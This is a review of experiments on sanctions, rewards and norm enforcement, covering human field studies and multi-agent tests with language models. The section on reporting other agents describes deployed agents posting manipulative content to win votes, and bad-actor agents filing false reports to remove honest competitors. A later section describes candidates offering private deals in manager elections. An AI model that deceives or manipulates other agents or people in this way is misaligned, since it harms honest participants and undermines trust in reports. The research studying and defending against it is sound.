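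The Indonesian groups punished 21.5 times on average, about twice as often as those in Brazil (10.9) and Peru (10.5). They also punished large violations far more reliably. Someone who cleared four plots more than the group average could expect about four punishments in Indonesia, but only about one in the other countries. As a result, participants in Indonesia earned most by clearing the group average, while those in Brazil and Peru earned most by clearing about three plots more than the average.

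Angelsen and Naime expected more punishment in Indonesia and Peru, where communities manage forests together, than in Brazil, where farmers own their land individually. Peru did not fit this prediction. Angelsen and Naime suggest instead that Indonesians have stronger norms of equality and are readier to confront people who break norms, and they cite international surveys that are consistent with this. But the experiment covered only eight villages in one region of each country, and the Indonesian site also had much less deforestation than the others, so the results are better evidence that punishment varies between places than of why it varies.

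### Unequal groups and enforcement budgets

In half of the sessions, Angelsen and Naime let three members of each group clear up to eight plots and the other three up to four. Unequal groups punished more often than equal ones (16.9 punishments compared with 11.7), but the difference was statistically clear only in Indonesia. In a laboratory experiment they discuss, unequal groups punished less than equal ones. They suggest that inequality helped the laboratory participants agree on how much each should take, but may have made agreement harder in the villages.

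This inequality is in how much people can take from the resource. Everyone paid the same price to punish, and everyone could afford it. Kingsley's players were more like the settlement's hunters, because they had to pay for punishment out of what they had earned in the same round. But even in a selfish group, each player earned about 90 units per round, enough to punish many times. Neither experiment shows what people do when those who would normally enforce a norm have nothing left to spend.

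### Rewards and the choice of where to live

Most of these experiments use negative-sum punishment, whereas the settlement's cleaners depend on transfers. In 2011, Daniel Balliet, Laetitia Mulder and Paul Van Lange combined 187 results from experiments with rewards and punishments. Both increased cooperation, and their effects did not differ statistically significantly. The analysis compared how much people cooperated, not how much the group had left afterwards. It also doesn't settle whether rewards or punishments work better for a role that only a few members need to take.

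People may also choose to join groups that sanction. In a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, participants chose before each of 30 rounds between a group without sanctions and one whose members could reward and punish one another. About a third chose the sanctioning group at first. By the end, nearly everyone had joined it, and its members contributed almost everything they had.

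This is a small-scale version of the migration between groups that Yaman and colleagues' model leaves out. Newcomers to the sanctioning group also tended to adopt its habits, including punishment, although they could have left the punishing to others. However, participants could switch groups freely, and the experimenters had designed both sets of rules. Moving to a different village is harder, and its norms may not be obvious from outside.

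### Communities that enforce their own norms

Outside the laboratory, people can sanction one another by withholding company, trade and help as well as money. Fehr and Gächter cite an account of British mining communities during the 1984 strike. Supporters of the strike boycotted shops and cinemas and expelled strike-breakers from football teams, bands and choirs. Miners were choosing between two activities with unequal pay, since strikers gave up wages for a shared cause while strike-breakers went on earning. Such sanctions resemble the refusal to help in models of reputation. However, we cannot tell from an account of a single dispute how many miners stayed on strike because of the sanctions.

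Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd's 2011 study of the Turkana, herders in Kenya, offers a closer parallel to the settlement's soldiers. Turkana warriors raid neighbouring peoples for cattle in parties of up to several hundred men, many of whom are not relatives or close acquaintances. The Turkana have no central authority that could force anyone to fight. Each man who fights risks his life, while those who hang back or desert can still benefit from the raid.

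The community judges such cases itself. It may criticise a coward or deserter, and in serious cases men of his own age group beat him. The age group shares the work of enforcement, so no single punisher has to carry the whole burden or face the man's anger alone. Men are sanctioned mainly for how they behave after joining a raid, so these sanctions are better evidence about keeping people in a dangerous role than about getting them to choose it.

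None of the experiments described here tests that choice directly. To test it, researchers would have to offer people several jobs with unequal pay, make the group's income depend on the worst-paid job, and let members decide whether to compensate whoever took it. They could then vary how much the other members earned and see at what level of earnings the payments stopped.

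## Tests with language-model agents

Like the people in those experiments, agents built on large language models can read the rules of a game before they play it. A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Researchers make it play by sending it a prompt that describes the situation and treating its reply as a decision.

A sanction affects a language-model agent differently from the learners in the simulations. When a cleaner in Yaman and colleagues' settlement receives no reward for a step, the learning rule lowers its estimate of the value of cleaning by a tenth. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. In the tests described here, the weights stay fixed throughout the game, so a penalty does not reinforce any behaviour. It may still inform the agent, but only through text, such as a lower figure for its last earnings. In several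 of these tests the prompt covers only the last five rounds, so a penalty from six rounds ago has no effect unless the agent mentioned it in a later note to itself.

A language model can also respond to the threat of punishment faster than an agent that learns by reinforcement, because it may contribute more as soon as it reads that others can punish it. But it will do so only if it takes its earnings into account, which depends on its training and prompt. Some researchers tell their agents to earn as much as they can, while others deliberately give them no goal.

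For these agents, it may therefore help to think of a sanction mainly as a public signal. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) follow earlier work by Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast in defining a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by sanctions that everyone can see. When a group penalises one member, everyone watching can learn what the group forbids without losing anything themselves.

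### Learning a hidden norm from other agents' penalties

NormGym tests whether language models can learn in this way. A newcomer enters a simulated place, such as a café, with two errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Six to ten agents move around the room, and all except the newcomer follow scripts. A hidden norm applies to everyone. The 50 possible norms are all arbitrary, such as a ban on using a certain door or a rule that the queue must zigzag. If an agent breaks the norm, a red cross marks that agent for one step. The program imposes this sanction automatically, so no agent has to decide whether to enforce the norm.

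The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm, and at least one other agent breaks it during that time. The newcomer then acts on its final written belief in new episodes, in which the shortest route always breaks the norm. It succeeds if it completes both errands without breaking the norm.

Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3 per cent of episodes, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0 per cent. Four smaller models succeeded in less than 4 per cent. The best model reached 95.7 per cent of its goals, so the errands themselves were easy for it. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 90.7 per cent of episodes when the researchers told it the norm, so following a known norm was not the main difficulty either. The human figure of 88 per cent is less useful for comparison because it takes the best result among about four people for each of 25 norms. It shows that the task is possible, but not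 how well a typical person does.

The models' beliefs improved most after they broke the norm themselves, less after another agent broke it, and hardly at all when other agents moved without penalty. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed for 56 steps that agents must keep their distance from members of other social groups. Other agents made 173 moves that contradicted this belief during those steps, but the model gave it up only after it was penalised itself.

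Part of this weakness may come from the prompt, which keeps a lasting record of violations but shows only the last ten steps of everything else. Evidence that a behaviour is allowed therefore soon drops out of the prompt. Even so, about 30 of the 173 moves would have been visible at any time, and a single one should have been enough to rule out the belief.

If agents learn mainly from their own penalties, public sanctions are much less useful, because the group has to penalise each newcomer for breaking the norm before the newcomer learns it. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents avoid this because their classifiers learn from a shared record of punished and unpunished behaviour. Li and colleagues tried to train a small, four-billion-parameter language model to learn from others' sanctions. The best of their four training methods raised its success on unfamiliar norms from 0 to 13.7 per cent, but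 the model's beliefs still barely changed after it observed others.

### Choosing a group that can sanction

Newcomers in NormGym never sanction anyone, but in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), agents decide both whether to sanction and whether to join a group that allows it. The paper adapts the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues in which people chose between two groups. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joins a group with sanctions or one without, and receives 20 tokens to keep or contribute. The program multiplies each group's contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally among that group's members.

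Members of the sanctioning group can then spend up to 20 further tokens on one another and keep the rest. Each token spent gives another member either a reward of 1 or a penalty of 3. A reward therefore leaves the group's total unchanged, while each token spent on punishment reduces it by 4. Both groups must have received the 20 tokens, because some models earned more than they could have if the other group had gone without. The paper describes the allowance only for the sanctioning group, and giving it to that group alone would have given models a strong reason to join.

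An agent earns 52 tokens per round if everyone contributes fully and 40 if nobody contributes. The researchers tested ordinary models and reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Type | Contribution (out of 20) | Rounds in the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Tokens earned per round |
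|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | ordinary | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | ordinary | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | ordinary | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | ordinary | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
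| o1-preview | reasoning | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | reasoning | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

People in the original experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average and punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all.

Changing an agent's incentives here takes more tokens with rewards than with punishment. If all seven agents are in one group, an agent that withholds its 20 tokens gains 15.4. The others can offset that gain with about 5 tokens of punishment, but they would need 15.4 tokens of rewards to make contributing equally attractive. They would also have to reward contributors more than free riders, because rewards that everyone gives to everyone cancel out.

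Rewards leave the group's total earnings unchanged, so without punishment an agent's average earnings would be 40 plus 0.6 for each token it contributed. That gives 48.2 for GPT-4o, almost exactly what it earned. Llama contributed 5 more tokens per round than GPT-4o but earned less, because punishment destroyed about 4.4 tokens per agent each round. GPT-4o-mini lost 7.5 to punishment, which left it barely above the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed. With high reasoning effort, o3-mini lost more than 10 and ended below 40.

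Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models struggle to cooperate. The agents' explanations support this for o1-mini, which contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of its decisions. It usually joined the group without sanctions and then gave the reason that contributing nothing would earn it most, because nobody there could enforce cooperation. But every reasoning model in the study came from OpenAI, so the cause could be another aspect of how OpenAI trained them rather than their reasoning. The three versions of o3-mini differ only in how much they reason, and their average contribution rose with more reasoning. This trend is uncertain too, because the high-effort version ran only once, as did o1-preview.

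### Punishment that does not raise contributions

Agents in that study could always join the sanctioning group, so it cannot show how much they would have contributed if sanctions had not existed. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft by an independent researcher, compares games with and without sanctions. Six sizes of the model Qwen 2.5 played the public goods game from the earlier example, in groups of four over ten rounds. In one condition, agents could also assign up to 10 punishment points to each of the others. Each point took 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target.

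| Model size (billion parameters) | Last contribution, no punishment | Last contribution, with punishment | Change in punishment received per extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | +0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | +0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | +0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | +0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

Punishment lowered the final contribution at every model size, but raised it by about 12 tokens in the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison. Three of the six models punished generous agents more than they punished other agents. Only the largest model clearly directed its punishment at agents that contributed little.

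In people, antisocial punishment may be revenge, but Teo finds almost no link in the models between being punished in one round and punishing in the next. Two of the three models punished high contributors in the first round, before anyone had been punished. Teo suggests that they react to whichever contribution stands out, but the seven-billion-parameter model did the opposite in its first round. The pattern also reversed between model sizes, and its strength varied considerably with the wording of the prompt, so Teo treats it as provisional.

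The prompts may explain much of the failure. Teo reprints them in an appendix, and the prompts for contributions do not mention punishment. They list what each agent contributed in earlier rounds and what the prompted agent earned. If agents received these prompts in the punishment condition, they could notice a penalty only as an unexplained loss and could not foresee one. The prompt for punishing shows only the current round's contributions, so an agent deciding whom to punish would not know that anyone had punished it. We should then expect neither deterrence nor revenge. Teo instead attributes the lower contributions to the cost of the sanctions, because renaming them "fees" or "deductions" made no consistent difference.

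The punishment counts may also be too low, because the program recorded zero punishment when it could not read an agent's answer.

The two studies appear to disagree about whether sanctions help language models cooperate, but differences in their design could explain this. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues told their agents about the sanctions before they contributed and showed them the sanctions from earlier rounds. They also allowed rewards, and most of their models are much more capable than Qwen 2.5. Their cooperative models may have contributed because of the sanctions or because they tend to contribute anyway. Teo's models already gave between 8 and 16 tokens in the last round without punishment, much more than people give by then in such games, so punishment had less room to increase contributions.

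### Agents that follow an assigned strategy

Researchers can avoid the question of whether a model will punish by telling it to. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, did this to recreate Boyd and Richerson's model of punishment. Eight agents, all running on Llama-3-70B, eat out in groups of four and split the bill. Each can order a budget meal or a more expensive one that the others help to pay for. The prompt assigns every agent one of four strategies:

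| Strategy | Orders | Punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctant cooperator | the expensive meal until punished, then the budget meal | nobody |
| Easy-going cooperator | the budget meal | nobody |
| Cooperator-punisher | the budget meal | those who order the expensive meal |
| Moralist | the budget meal | those who order the expensive meal, and those who fail to punish |

Easy-going cooperators are second-order free riders, and moralists enforce a metanorm against them. After each meal, an agent A compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen agent B and copies B's strategy with probability

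1 / (1 + e^(−(payoff of B − payoff of A)))

If B is ahead by 3 points, A switches 95 per cent of the time. A single punishment can therefore make an agent abandon its strategy.

The researchers ran six simulations of ten meals each, combining two starting populations with three rules for how many points a punisher and its target lose. When a punisher lost 1 point and its target lost 3 or 6, the reluctant cooperators disappeared and only punishers and moralists remained. When the prompt let the model choose the amounts, reluctant cooperators took over in both populations. The researchers infer that the model chose penalties that were too small.

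The language model contributed less to these results than it may seem, because the formula decided which agents changed strategy. Llama always ordered the meal its strategy called for, so the experiment shows that it can carry out a metanorm when told to. At least half of the agents also started as punishers or moralists. With one run per condition and only eight agents, chance also affected the results. In one population the moralists took over at a penalty of 6 but not at 3, and in the other the reverse happened. Once nobody orders the expensive meal, punishers and moralists earn the same, so chance decides which of them spreads.

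### Norms that agents vote on

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, give agents more freedom. Their agents share a stock of fish that grows back according to the same logistic equation as the settlement model's pasture. In each round, an agent decides how much effort to put into fishing and whether to punish another agent. Punishment reduces the wealth of both the punisher and the punished. Each agent then proposes a norm in its own words, and the group votes on the proposals. The winning norm appears in everyone's next prompt. Agents are not told how their payoffs are calculated, so they have to work out from results how much fishing is too much.

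A run ends when the fish are nearly gone, when the first agent starves, or after 50 rounds. A group can therefore fail by fishing too little as well as too much. When fish grew back quickly, groups of DeepSeek-R1 agents often lasted close to the full 50 rounds, while groups of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 lasted about 30. DeepSeek-R1 kept adjusting its norms and cautiously raised the catch late in the game, but GPT-4o hardly changed its targets. When fish grew back slowly, smaller models collapsed early whatever attitudes the researchers gave them at the start.

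DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, so its success conflicts with the claim that reasoning undermines cooperation. But the two games reward different things. In the public goods game, an agent that works through the stated payoffs can see that it earns the most by contributing nothing. In the fishery, agents aren't given a payoff formula, and careful calculation may help them find a sustainable catch. They also set a common limit by vote before they fish. A fair test would run the same pairs of reasoning and ordinary models in both games.

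Gupta and colleagues also tested three of the models with parts of the system removed. Groups that could neither vote on norms nor see how successful their peers were survived for 16.2 rounds on average. Groups that could see their peers' success but not vote survived for 17.6 rounds, while those that could only vote survived for 27.1. In these experiments, a stated norm thus helped groups survive longer than the chance to copy successful agents did.

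The researchers tested the effect of punishment in groups of agents that followed fixed rules instead of using a language model. When they switched punishment off after 15 rounds, those groups overfished and collapsed sooner. This result supports the design of the simulation, but it does not show how much punishment helped the language-model groups survive. The norm those groups voted for may have helped them as shared information, whether or not anyone enforced it.

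### Reporting other agents

Competing agents have a further reason to sanction one another, because a penalty for a rival can benefit them even if the rival did nothing wrong. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, point to early signs of related problems among deployed agents. On MoltBook, a social network where people let their AI agents interact, some agents have posted manipulative content to win votes from other agents. These votes, a form of peer reward, encouraged behaviour that most communities would want to prevent.

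Ye and Steinhardt simulate marketing on social media, competition between chatbots, and a shared fishery. Agents know the norms in advance and can report violations. In the simplest version, the platform removes any agent that someone reports, and a removed agent earns nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds. Peers thus do the monitoring, but a central platform imposes the penalty. False accusations are a serious problem here, but second-order free riding is not, because reporting does not reduce an agent's reward.

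Half of the agents in each simulation were bad actors. Some were models that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code, and others had prompts that told them to win at all costs. The trained models broke the norms more often than well-behaved agents. They also used false reports to get rid of competitors, although their training included nothing about reporting. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the simplest system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones.

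In the fishery, the same models' reports were mostly accurate. An agent that overfishes harms everyone who shares the lake, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting the overfisher. In the other two settings, an agent gains as much from removing an honest competitor as from removing a dishonest one. Schmid and colleagues' learners likewise profited from penalising agents that had contributed.

Ye and Steinhardt compare four ways of making reports more reliable. In the first, a small language model checks each report before the platform acts. In the second, the platform also removes any agent whose report fails the check. The other two give each reporter a reputation that determines how much its reports count:

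reputation = (2 + accurate reports) / (3 + accurate reports + weight of false reports)

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. In the basic version, each false report has a weight of 1. In the escalating version, the weight grows with every false report, for example 3 for the first, 6 for the second and 9 for the third. After three accurate and three false reports, an agent has a reputation of 0.56 in the basic version but only 0.21 in the escalating one. Under escalation, an agent that is sometimes honest therefore cannot keep its influence if it continues to make false reports.

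The table compares these systems on the trained bad actors. A score of 1 means that a system distinguished bad agents from good ones no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better.

| System | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check reports first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
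| Basic reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Escalating reputation | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Checking reports helped in all 12 combinations of setting and type of bad actor. Removing false reporters worked very well against agents whose prompts told them to abuse the system, but worse than chance among the chatbots in the table. This rule removed many honest reporters because good agents and the checker sometimes make mistakes. The escalating reputation system came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, and it often needed fewer checks than a system that examines every report.

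These scores depend on another language model's judgement of who broke the norms. That model agreed with a more expensive judge in 81 to 89 per cent of cases, and its errors were usually missed violations. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a more sophisticated adversary could target the checker, but they did not test this.

### Enforcement as a role

In all of these tests, agents have the same choices, apart from any strategies the researchers assign. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) instead makes enforcement a separate role. Five agents play a public goods game for 20 rounds. One of them is the manager, and only the manager can see what each worker contributes. Each round, the manager can spend up to 10 tokens on punishment and another 10 on rewards, all from its own earnings. Each token spent takes 3 tokens from a worker or gives a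 worker 3.

A worker that keeps all 20 tokens gains 13.6, so the manager has to spend 5 tokens to make free riding unprofitable. If the worker then contributes fully, the manager receives 6.4 more tokens in every later round. The manager can therefore recover what it spends on enforcement even without a salary, and its budget is large enough to deter two complete free riders at once.

The researchers report that managers greatly increased cooperation among the least cooperative models. Grok 3 agents contributed something in 16 per cent of decisions in the baseline and 100 per cent with a manager. But the groups with managers could also exchange messages, while the baseline groups could not. In a separate experiment without managers, messages alone raised Grok 3's rate from 4.5 to 95 per cent. Qwen Plus reached 62 per cent with messages alone and between 56 and 76 per cent with a manager.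 Most of the improvement may therefore come from communication. The baselines also varied widely. Without managers or messages, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 96 per cent of the time in one experiment and 55.5 per cent in another.

Groups that mixed different models allow a better comparison, because they could communicate in both conditions. With an elected manager, agents contributed something in at least 99 per cent of decisions. Without one, that share fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mixture that included Qwen, and by half a point in the one that did not. Four Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents kept a single Qwen agent contributing without a manager, but where Qwen and Grok were both present, the two drifted towards contributing nothing. A group may need an enforcer only when more than one of its agents is inclined to free ride.

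The study also tested paying agents to enforce. Every five rounds, the group elected a manager, and candidates could send private messages to voters. When the manager was unpaid, only Claude and Qwen offered private deals. With a salary of 5 tokens per round, Gemini, DeepSeek V3 and Grok also offered them, and Qwen's rate rose from 12 to 26 deals per 100 decisions. GPT-4o never offered any. Single-model groups kept the same manager through all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in only 8.3 per cent of elections.

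A salary therefore made agents compete for the role, but it did not ensure the group chose the best enforcer. Grok rarely contributed as a worker in the baseline, yet groups it managed earned nearly as much as those managed by Claude. GPT-4o contributed reliably but was not among the best elected managers. Because the experimenters set the salary, these elections do not show whether workers would give up their own tokens to fill a role that nobody wanted.
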